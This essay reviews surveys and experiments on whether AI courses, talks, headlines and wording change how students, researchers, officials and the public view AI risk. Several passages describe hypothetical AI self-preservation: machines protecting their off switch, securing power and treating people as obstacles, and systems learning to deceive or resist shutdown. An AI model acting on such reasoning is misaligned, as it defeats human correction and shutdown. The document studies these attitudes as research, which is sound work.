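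*Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that engineering students put the probability of catastrophic consequences from AI at 46.7% on average. Their answers clustered around 21% and 61%, so the average falls between a less worried group and a more worried one. The paper contrasts the average with a figure of 5% from AI experts, but the experts' figure was for human extinction, whereas a student could count mass unemployment as a catastrophe.

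### What the public fears

Many people pictured AI as a robot before chatbots became common. In a UK survey that Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019, 155 of 622 descriptions of AI, or about 25%, equated it with robots. None of the four approaches to AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook requires a body, so these respondents probably got their picture elsewhere. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because hundreds of millions of people have since used text chatbots.

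More recent polls show that people are worried about AI, especially about how it could affect their own lives. In the Harvard Youth Poll, as summarised in *Nearly Six in Ten Young Americans View AI as Employment Risk* (2025), 59% of 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. While 44% expected AI to take away opportunities, 14% expected it to create new ones. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises earlier surveys in the United States and Europe, in which people were concerned about privacy, job losses and the erosion of human oversight. "Erosion of human oversight" could refer to a welfare office letting software decide who gets benefits, or to a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

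*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* provides the best direct comparison of present and extreme risks. Across several experiments, participants consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to cause them, but considered the two about equally serious in their impact. People can therefore rank extinction low because they think it is unlikely, even if they think it would matter a great deal.

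People who are more worried about their jobs may also support strict rules on superintelligence. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*, reports a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that in January 2026, 55% of voters in closely contested Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its potential growth. The institute's polling supports a campaign for AI legislation, and the question does not separate one risk from another, so the 55% could include voters who fear higher electricity bills as well as those who fear extinction.

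None of these polls shows what respondents had studied. Pollsters could easily ask whether respondents had ever taken an AI course, but so few adults have that the answers might be of little use. If 3% of a sample of 1,000 had taken one, that would be only 30 people, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in views.

### AI literacy and worry

Researchers who want to know whether better-informed people are more worried usually measure AI literacy instead of recording who has taken a course. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), the usual definition covers the skills to "critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate with AI, and to use it at home and at work. Researchers test people's knowledge, have them carry out projects, or ask them to rate themselves. These methods can give different results, because someone may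 use a chatbot well without knowing how it works, or may overrate themselves.

The clearest link is between higher AI literacy and lower anxiety about AI. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found a correlation of −0.434 between literacy and anxiety among 1,482 nursing students, which means that literacy scores account for about 19% of the variation in anxiety. That is a substantial link by the standards of survey research. But students with higher literacy were also more confident in their own ability to use AI (0.509), and more confident students were less anxious (−0.425). Nurses who feel able to cope with new software may well be less anxious about it, even if they have no view on whether AI could discriminate against their patients or escape human control.

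By contrast, the computing students in Yu and colleagues' survey were more concerned than other students about specific risks. Concern is different from anxiety. An engineer, for example, may calmly believe that a bridge is dangerous. A course could therefore make students less anxious about AI but more convinced that it is risky, and a single question about "worry" would not separate the two effects.

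*A double-edged impact of AI literacy* takes this possibility into account by treating literacy as affecting people's willingness to use AI products through their beliefs about AI's risks and its benefits to society. Its literacy scale includes the statement "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", so a person's score depends partly on how well they say they can judge AI. One of its statements about risk concerns people losing their jobs. A learner could agree strongly with both statements without having encountered the rational agent or the ladder, so neither statement would show whether a course had taught those ideas.

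### Researchers who know the arguments

Nearly all AI researchers have studied AI, which might make them the best group for testing the influence of textbook ideas. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them, including graduate students, about their familiarity with particular ideas. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.) Most of the people Field invited had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% of those who received an invitation responded.

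Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms included "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, and "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is an example of instrumental convergence. Only 21% of respondents said they knew that term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For logistic regression, a standard statistical method, 2% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

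People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the differences in opinion.

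Field identifies two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field for the stronger claim that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their different exposure to safety ideas.

The survey does not show that knowing about AI safety makes researchers more worried, because the worry could just as well come first. A researcher who already fears losing control of AI has a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its vocabulary, while one who thinks the fear absurd will probably read something else. A third factor may also cause both. A doctoral student whose supervisor works on AI safety will hear the terms every week, and will also have colleagues who take the danger seriously and perhaps a salary that depends on doing so.

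The table shows average agreement with some of Field's statements, where 1 is strong disagreement and 5 is strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
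| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field had also attended. They could still have produced much of the link between knowledge and worry. Of the roughly 25 respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight, only about four agreed that people can always turn AIs off. About ten would have been expected to agree if knowing the term made no difference. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers who all disagreed, and the other 15 agreed at the usual rate of 41%, about six would have agreed. Other factors would then have to explain a difference of only about two people.

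Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many had evidently reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term well, perhaps from Russell, a film or their own reasoning, so familiarity with a term is a poor measure of whether someone has met the idea behind it.

The survey also suggests that the kind of knowledge matters, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. Corvino and Li's comparison of the two Chinese universities fits this pattern. Respondents at the university with more general familiarity with AI were more doubtful about superhuman machines. Neither survey includes a question about introductory courses. Field randomly assigned respondents short texts, including one by Russell, but found no clear effect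 on their opinions.

Some of these answers may already be out of date. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and mathematical research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about. AI has since become much better at research, so the same people might now answer differently even if they have never read a paper on AI safety.

### The dispute over wording

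For the largest survey of AI researchers, the research organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses. Half of the respondents put the probability of AI causing human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 5% or more. In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey started an argument about whether its questions had produced the alarm.

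Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that can outperform a human at every task. He thinks almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

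The assumption can change the numbers a lot. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone will ever build such a machine, and a 10% chance that it would lead to catastrophe if they did. The researcher should answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine exists, but the overall chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. A reader who sees only the 10% figure will think the researcher is more than twice as worried as they are.

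Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted answering the AI Impacts survey because it did not specify how extinction would happen or what the imagined AI could do. He also feared that such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent present harms. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond because they get less email. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that support work on existential risk.

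Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be "at least one survey" about it. Grace did not think such a survey had to replace research on other concerns, and said the team had responded to earlier criticism by inviting more people and covering more conferences than before. Grace had also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

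Grace's reply is a good defence of asking about extinction, since nobody can find out what researchers think of it without mentioning it, but it is a weaker defence of the 5% as a measurement. The headlines also left out half of the question, which covered people permanently losing power to machines as well as extinction. A respondent who feared only the loss of power could have answered 5% and been counted among those who expect AI to "wipe out humanity". The earlier survey by Krafft and colleagues listed existential threat among several issues, and fewer researchers considered it relevant than said the same of discrimination.

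Polls of the public show similar differences. Corvino and Li report that in 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, got lower estimates when it asked about the next 10 or 50 years instead. YouGov also found that 58% to 61% supported a pause in AI development, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities found 51% support after changing the question to say that "some" technology leaders, rather than "more than 1,000", had called for a pause. The two organisations used different samples, so the wording may not fully explain the differences.

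Even Field's statements, which came from interviews with researchers, may not capture the textbook argument. One is that drives for self-preservation will "spontaneously emerge", but Russell's coffee-fetching robot would protect its off switch without any such drive. Another is that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals". Someone who accepts Russell's argument could agree with this, because people supply the goals in the standard model, and would then look like a sceptic. This may be why safety researchers differed so little from the others on self-preservation and so much on the off switch.

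### Legislators and local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the best survey of officials. It covered 1,028 elected officials of US counties, towns and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Large majorities expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, and 56% expected it to make war between great powers more likely. Almost half expected it to reduce local jobs. On bias and discrimination, 21% did not know what effect AI would have and 28% were neutral. The published results do not cover loss of control.

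ChatGPT came out between the two waves, so the survey offers a rough test of whether news changed officials' minds. Support for government regulation of AI rose significantly, especially among Republicans, but expectations of AI's effects did not change significantly. Officials may have come to favor regulation more because AI seemed nearer or because the subject had become politically respectable, without changing their view of what AI would do. However, Hatz and colleagues gave each official only some of the questions, so the survey could have missed a modest change in expectations.

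Hatz and colleagues recorded officials' highest level of education but not what they had studied, so their education results can't show whether AI teaching affected officials' views. More educated officials were more likely to expect increased surveillance, by about 0.1 points per level of education on a five-point scale, and slightly less likely to expect a greater risk of war. When asked, 54% said they would not feel "adequately informed" to make decisions about AI.

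National politicians have given similar answers. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, found that 44% of British MPs were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Security specialists are more certain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. They were also very confident that AI would operate "outside of human control" within ten years, though that phrase could describe either a drone that flies without a pilot or a system that nobody can correct. According to the institute's Mariami Tkeshelashvili, only a "sizable minority" feared that people would lose control of AI with very harmful results.

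### What campaigners say lawmakers did not know

Campaigners have met many lawmakers in person, and their accounts add some detail, although the campaigners have an interest in showing that lawmakers need their help. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings of UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that by March 2026 the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

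García Martínez recalls that parliamentarians were "very surprised" to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. Russell and Norvig had warned of unintended learned behaviour in the third edition of their textbook, but these lawmakers had apparently not absorbed the warning. An American advocate whom García Martínez quotes met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model reaches its answers. The advocate also met a district office director who needed material explaining what a data centre is. However, campaigners are more likely to retell meetings with baffled politicians than with well-informed ones.

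More than 100 UK parliamentarians have supported ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement adapts the ladder, crediting "specialised AIs" with benefits to science and medicine but warning that superintelligent ones would endanger national and global security. In 2016, the White House used much the same distinction to argue that superintelligence should have little influence on policy.

A signature is better evidence of belief than a copied definition, because the politician has to defend it in public, but it is still imperfect. García Martínez says that support grew faster once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, because they introduced colleagues and constituents wrote in. Some later supporters may have trusted a colleague or wanted to please voters, without having studied the argument. Those who agreed to a briefing were probably more open to it than those who refused. Surveys of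 volunteers have the same problem. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people at a Harvard event put the risk at 50.5% on average before the event began.

The campaign has also put its wording into proposed legislation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes an amendment, sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would require a minister to report on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent superintelligence, though Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

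### Where officials learned what AI is

None of these surveys or accounts shows where officials got their idea of AI. García Martínez comes closest. She says that what a meeting was like depended less on a lawmaker's party than on things like a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology, but not whether lawmakers with such a background were more or less worried.

Russell and Norvig's textbook is unlikely to have directly influenced most of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey, given their ages. Of the 848 who gave a birth year, the typical official was born between 1956 and 1960, and so was at least 34 when the first edition came out in 1995. Only about 21% were born in 1971 or later and could have read it during an ordinary undergraduate degree, and most of those presumably studied other subjects. The others could have met its ideas later, through a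 briefing paper, a newspaper or a colleague who had taken the course, but the survey questions do not distinguish such officials from those who have never heard of a rational agent.

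## Experiments and before-and-after studies of teaching and wording

People who take a general AI course usually say afterwards that they understand AI better, but their teachers have seldom asked whether they also see it as more dangerous than before. Teachers and speakers who tried to persuade audiences that AI could cause human extinction did ask about this, and found that people became more worried, at least on the day of the session. The strongest evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who reads what, but researchers have used these to test headlines, short readings and single words rather than whole courses.

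### What general courses measured

In autumn 2023 the University of Texas at Austin opened a one-credit online course to its whole community, and 788 people signed up, from undergraduates to retired professors. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) describes the 14 weekly lectures, which began with topics such as search and probability and went on to disinformation, bias and jobs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the thirteenth lecture, on AI alignment and existential threats, including loss of control.

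In a final survey, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on ten statements, both as they were then and as they remembered being before the course. The average rating rose on every statement, by 0.97 to 1.37 points. "I can differentiate AI science from science fiction" rose by 1.03 and "I am literate about the societal implications of AI" by 1.28. None of the ten statements concerns how likely or how serious any harm is, so a student could agree strongly with both quoted statements whether they had decided that Aaronson's subject was a real danger or nonsense.

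Collecting the "before" and "after" ratings together at the end of the course makes students judge both by the same standard. People often do not know at the start how little they know, so a student who gives themselves a 4 in August may learn a great deal and still give themselves a 4 in December. But asking for both ratings at the end also makes the purpose of the question obvious, and few people who have attended 14 lectures want to report that they learned nothing. Researchers call this tendency to give the hoped-for answer a demand effect. About 70% of the 145 respondents were undergraduates, for whom the survey counted towards the course grade. (The figures for the ten statements come from 150 or 151 people, a small discrepancy that Biswas and colleagues do not explain.) People who had lost interest were probably under-represented, since the live audience fell from 387 in the first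 week to 170 later.

A smaller course at New York University did record how people felt about AI. *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes five 90-minute sessions without a teacher, in which small groups watch short videos and do exercises together. In one exercise, everyone writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup and the group discusses whose is best. The answer depends on whether they care most about taste, nutrition or ease. In a later session, participants learn that an algorithm's mistakes depend on the goals people set for it, an idea close to the standard model.

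The participants were mostly librarians and administrators. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.08 to 6.33 out of 10 in one group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another. The first group arrived concerned about AI and the second curious and excited, and these feelings stayed "fairly consistent". Only 12 people in the first group and 18 in the second completed both surveys, so Stoyanovich and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate change. The participants did adopt some of the course's wording. Afterward, their definitions of responsible AI included phrases such as "biases are addressed".

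A larger sample does not help if the before and after measurements differ. *'The World of AI'* (Siddharth, Prince and colleagues, 2025) reports on 168 first-year engineering students in India who took a 14-week course on AI's effects on the environment, society and work. Scores rose on all five measures, with the largest rise, from 5.0 to 9.0 out of 10, in proposing a solution to a problem with AI. However, the "before" scores came from each student's survey answers, and the "after" scores came from an outside evaluator's marks for group presentations. Students who had learned nothing might also score higher on a rehearsed presentation than on a first-day survey.

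Siddharth and colleagues also asked students how effectively the course had helped them overcome fears of losing jobs to AI. This question comes closer to measuring perceived risk, but it assumes that students were afraid and that a good course would reduce their fear. A student whose fears had grown, perhaps for good reason, could only give the course a low rating.

The Virginia Tech thesis *AI Education for the AI Generation* (2025) reports that computing students were aware of AI's ethical harms but indifferent to them. It proposes a two-lecture module on AI policy, which was piloted successfully in an introductory graduate course on machine learning. The pilot shows that a technical course can make room for such lectures, but not whether they made students less indifferent. A test of knowledge could not measure that, because the students already knew about the harms.

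Neither the Texas course nor the Indian one had a comparison group of untaught students. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) used a simple partial substitute. It measured four ethical attitudes before and after short modules in computing courses, and predicted in advance that each would shift more than agreement with a statement the teaching should not affect. Suppose agreement that programmers should consider ethics rises by 0.4 points, while agreement with the unrelated statement rises by 0.3. Most of the 0.4 then probably reflects a general tendency to agree more at the end of term. This check cannot rule out the influence of outside events, because a scandal about biased software could change the first answer but not the second.

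### Using AI, and hearing about its risks

One small study did find a decrease in perceived risk. Schotter, Kawas and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course*, followed a class of 31 at the University of Maine in autumn 2023. The students spent half the term learning to do creative work themselves, then returned to the same tasks with generative AI. Nine of them gave similar accounts in interviews. They had first feared that AI would take over their fields, but after using it and watching others use it, they doubted that it could, or expected society to push back.

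The students had apparently judged the risk by what the tools could do, as people outside a classroom might. Such a judgement can go out of date quickly. AI tools have improved greatly since 2023, so a student who repeated the exercise now might finish it more worried about work.

In *how my students think about ai*, dvd, an instructor at an American public university, describes students in global politics courses in spring and summer 2026. The assigned readings and lectures covered AI risk, including the arguments about loss of control. The students were extremely gloomy about jobs, and many raised their hands to agree that they would personally starve because of AI's economic effects. But most agreed that AI would not go "rogue", reasoning that it has no desires of its own and does nothing until someone types a prompt. Some suspected that companies talk about rogue AI to avoid blame, like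 a carmaker blaming "rogue cars" for faulty brakes.

They rejected the paperclip story because they thought a highly capable machine would know what people really wanted, which is much the same reason Teemu Roos of Elements of AI gives. They also accepted the distinction between narrow and general AI, but only because "the guy who grades the exam says so". An exam would have recorded that they had learned the distinction, and an evaluator might have taken this as evidence that the teaching had influenced their views.

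dvd did not survey the students beforehand, so the lectures may have shifted some of them from even greater scepticism. The account is also a summary of written work and voluntary discussion, in which the most talkative students may have counted for more. Another instructor, who had taught existential risk elsewhere, replied that some students had found the arguments convincing and many had not. Hearing the case for loss of control clearly does not guarantee that students will accept it, even from the person who marks their work.

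### A lesson designed to frighten

Anders (2011), in *AGI threat persuasion study*, had more success by trying much harder to persuade. In three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes, he used what he called "rational and non-rational methods of persuasion" to try to move students as far as possible towards believing that AGI would soon cause human extinction. He surveyed the students before and after.

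In one exercise, the students planned for a machine whose goal was to become the best possible chess player. They first suggested that it learn the rules and calculate moves. When Anders pointed out that a thunderstorm might cut off its power, they gave it a backup generator. He then asked what it would do if people did not want to install the generator. By removing one obstacle after another, the students worked out for themselves why a machine with a harmless goal might secure its power supply and treat people as a problem. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot rests on the same reasoning.

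Anders also played clips from *Terminator 2*, chosen partly for their ominous dialogue. After the sessions, the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact than they had before, a statistically significant shift. Because the sessions included both the chess exercise and the clips, there is no way to tell which caused the change.

Readers raised another objection in the comments on *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a post that publicised the study. One suspected that a competent teacher who believed in a threat, and whose students had to attend, could make any threat already in their minds seem worse. The same reader liked the idea of teaching another class that aliens were about to invade. If fear of aliens had risen as much as fear of AGI, the result would have been better evidence of Anders's skill as a teacher than of the argument's strength.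 Anders replied that the aim had been to test a method of persuasion, not to see what students would make of balanced evidence. The lesson achieved that aim, but it is only anecdotal evidence from one unusually determined teacher.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard. Soares is the president of MIRI and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book under discussion. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

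In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of power, using a version of the AI Impacts question with seven probability ranges. They told people to assume that nobody did much to impede the companies developing AI. Among the 89 people matched across the two surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

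The average hides a large difference between newcomers and people who already knew the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.) These groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more. People are naturally moved more by hearing an argument for the first time than for the tenth. The fall among experts is much less certain because it comes from only two people, but the table does show that none of the ten experts became more worried after an hour with Soares.

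The newcomers also became more certain. Confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among those who had known a little, compared with 0.3 points overall. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs and not just becoming confused. But the extra confidence may not have been justified, because a listener who knows little about a subject has difficulty noticing what a speaker has left out.

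The survey's figures are rough for two reasons. Kestin and Soares calculated the averages from the midpoints of the ranges, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% counted as rising by 20 points, and someone who moved from 41% to 59% counted as not changing. They also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might then report having known very little beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and the rest.

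Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so news or films could hardly have caused the change, as they might during a term-long course. Demand effects are a more serious alternative explanation, because people had just heard an author argue that AI will probably kill everyone when they answered his questions about whether it would. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree but does not remove it. The question's wording, which Thomas Dietterich had criticised in Scientific American, could have raised both averages, but it was the same each time, so it does not explain why the second was higher.

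Attendance was voluntary, and the audience was far more worried from the start than the researchers who answered the original question in 2023, whose average was 16.2%. This self-selection does not create a change between two surveys of the same people, but it limits whom the result applies to. People who spend an evening on a book with that title may be more willing than most to accept its argument. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second, perhaps because some left early. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise for all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

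Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study with a similar result, in which short explainers increased concern about AI risk and support for regulation among 100 participants. Like Soares, Wilson wants the public to be more worried, and considers a mass movement essential to making AGI safe. Wanting more public worry gives both of them a reason to measure persuasion, and is also a reason for others to repeat their studies.

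### Random assignment: readings and headlines

Randomly assigning people different texts and comparing the groups is the best way to separate the effect of an argument from demand effects and news. Field did this in the survey of AI researchers. Each respondent read one of four passages: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, or a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading.

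Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no passage produced a statistically significant change. The experiment tested the textbook author's own argument directly, but the test was weak because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If individual changes typically varied by about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, an experiment of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 points or more between two passages. It would probably have missed a real but modest effect.

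Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran much larger experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three studies in 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

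The table shows the effect of the catastrophic headlines compared with no headlines. The first column of results comes from the February or May study, and the second comes from the June study. The June study repeated the main measures with 4,800 new people.

| What people rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
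| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up by a point while the rest stay the same, which is a noticeable effect for five headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests, three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After they adjusted for this, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained clearly different from zero.

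The last row matters most for the argument that talk of doomsday distracts people from present harms. In May, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. A month later, it had disappeared. These experiments suggest that, at least for individual readers, concern about one danger does not reduce concern about another, contrary to what Roos feared.

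Hoes and Gilardi left two parts of Roos's case untested. They did not test whether reassuring people that runaway machines are science fiction, as Elements of AI does, raises or lowers concern about bias. They also studied individuals, not institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An agency with only ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect, even if individuals can worry about both bias and extinction.

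A message can also raise people's concern without leading them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the warnings with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they favour talking about more immediate harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a lecture that successfully teaches students about the risk of losing control of AI might still influence what they do, or how they vote, less than a lecture about the job market.

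### Calling it "AI"

A single word can change how people picture a system. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions, and asked what they associated with it. The table shows how much of the variation in the answers depended on the term.

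| Association | Variation explained by the term |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% |
| Tangible | 36% |
| Competent | 18% |
| Controllable | 14% |
| Human-like | 14% |
| Complex | 11% |

With ten terms and this many people, chance would explain about 2%, so all of these effects are real. The largest are the least surprising, since far more people have touched a computer than a "sophisticated statistical model". The results on control are more relevant to AI risk. People thought "artificial intelligence" was less controllable than a "computer", a "computer program" or even a "robot". They also thought it was more human-like than most of the other terms.

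Yet the term used for the system made no significant difference when people judged how well it would do 13 tasks compared with a human, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to read every term as meaning just "not a human". If so, wording affects first impressions most and matters less once people have something specific to judge.

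In a second experiment, 622 people read about a human manager or a system that either assigned maintenance work or evaluated employees. On the whole, they considered a system called an "algorithm" fairer and more trustworthy than one called "artificial intelligence". "Sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings when the system evaluated employees but the least favourable when it assigned work.

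A pollster who asks whether people can control "AI" may therefore get a more worried answer than one who asks about "computer programs", even if both mean the same software. This makes surveys that use different terms harder to compare. The finding does not show that learning a definition in a course has a similar effect, because Langer and colleagues changed the label without teaching participants anything. They also did not ask about job losses, discrimination or extinction.

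### A trial with two opening lectures

None of these studies measured what students believe a year after a course. The Harvard audience, Field's researchers and the readers of headlines all gave their final answers soon after the talk or text. By the following spring, the newcomers at Harvard might have forgotten Soares's argument, heard a good reply to it, or read the book and become even more worried.

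A university could test how the first lecture of an introductory AI course affects students' views of AI risk by randomising that lecture in a large course taught in many parallel sections. Both versions would explain the four approaches and the rational agent with the same examples. One version would then spend ten minutes on Russell and Norvig's objection to fixed objectives, including the calculation about the off switch. The other would omit the objection, as the text of Berkeley's slides does, and spend the ten minutes on the history of AI. The assignments and exam would be identical. The university should assign whole sections, because students who sit together discuss lectures, and it should record the lectures so that a better speaker does not give one version an advantage.

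The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 40% of students who heard the plain version would name loss of control as a serious risk a year later, and that the university wants to be able to detect a rise to 50%. If it assigned students individually, the number of answers it would need in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The 0.1 is the difference to be detected. The first bracket sets the reliability of the test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The second bracket measures how much the answers vary.

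Students in the same section share a teacher and influence each other, so 15 of them provide less information than 15 students from different sections. If the correlation between their answers is 0.02 and 15 students per section reply after a year, the university must multiply the 384 by 1 + 14 × 0.02, or 1.28. Each group then needs about 492 answers, from 33 sections. If each section starts with 25 students, the two groups need 1,650 students in total.

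Few universities teach 66 sections of one course in a term, but several could run the trial together or repeat it over a few years. Lecturers already copy each other's slides, so sharing two versions of a lecture would be easy. The trial could still miss a small effect, because detecting a rise from 40% to 43% would take more than 4,200 answers in each group, even before adjusting for the grouping of students into sections. A third version, on narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, would be interesting but would require another 33 sections.

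The researchers would survey students before the first lecture, at the end of term and a year later. They should start with an open question, such as "How might AI cause serious harm?", because a list of risks would suggest the answers. People who do not know which lecture a student heard should classify the replies. Students could then rate both named risks and described uses of AI, which produced very different answers in the survey by Yu and colleagues. In a separate question, the researchers would ask whether a machine could have a reason to avoid being switched off without being conscious. The answers would show whether students had understood the argument, even if they disagreed with it.

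To reduce demand effects, somebody other than the lecturer should send the survey. It should cover several technologies and not count towards the grade. Paying students would help get replies to the last survey, when many will have moved on. The researchers would also need to check that similar numbers had dropped out of each group. If the lecture on objectives made some students more interested in AI risk, those students might be more willing to answer questions about it, and the effect would look larger than it was.

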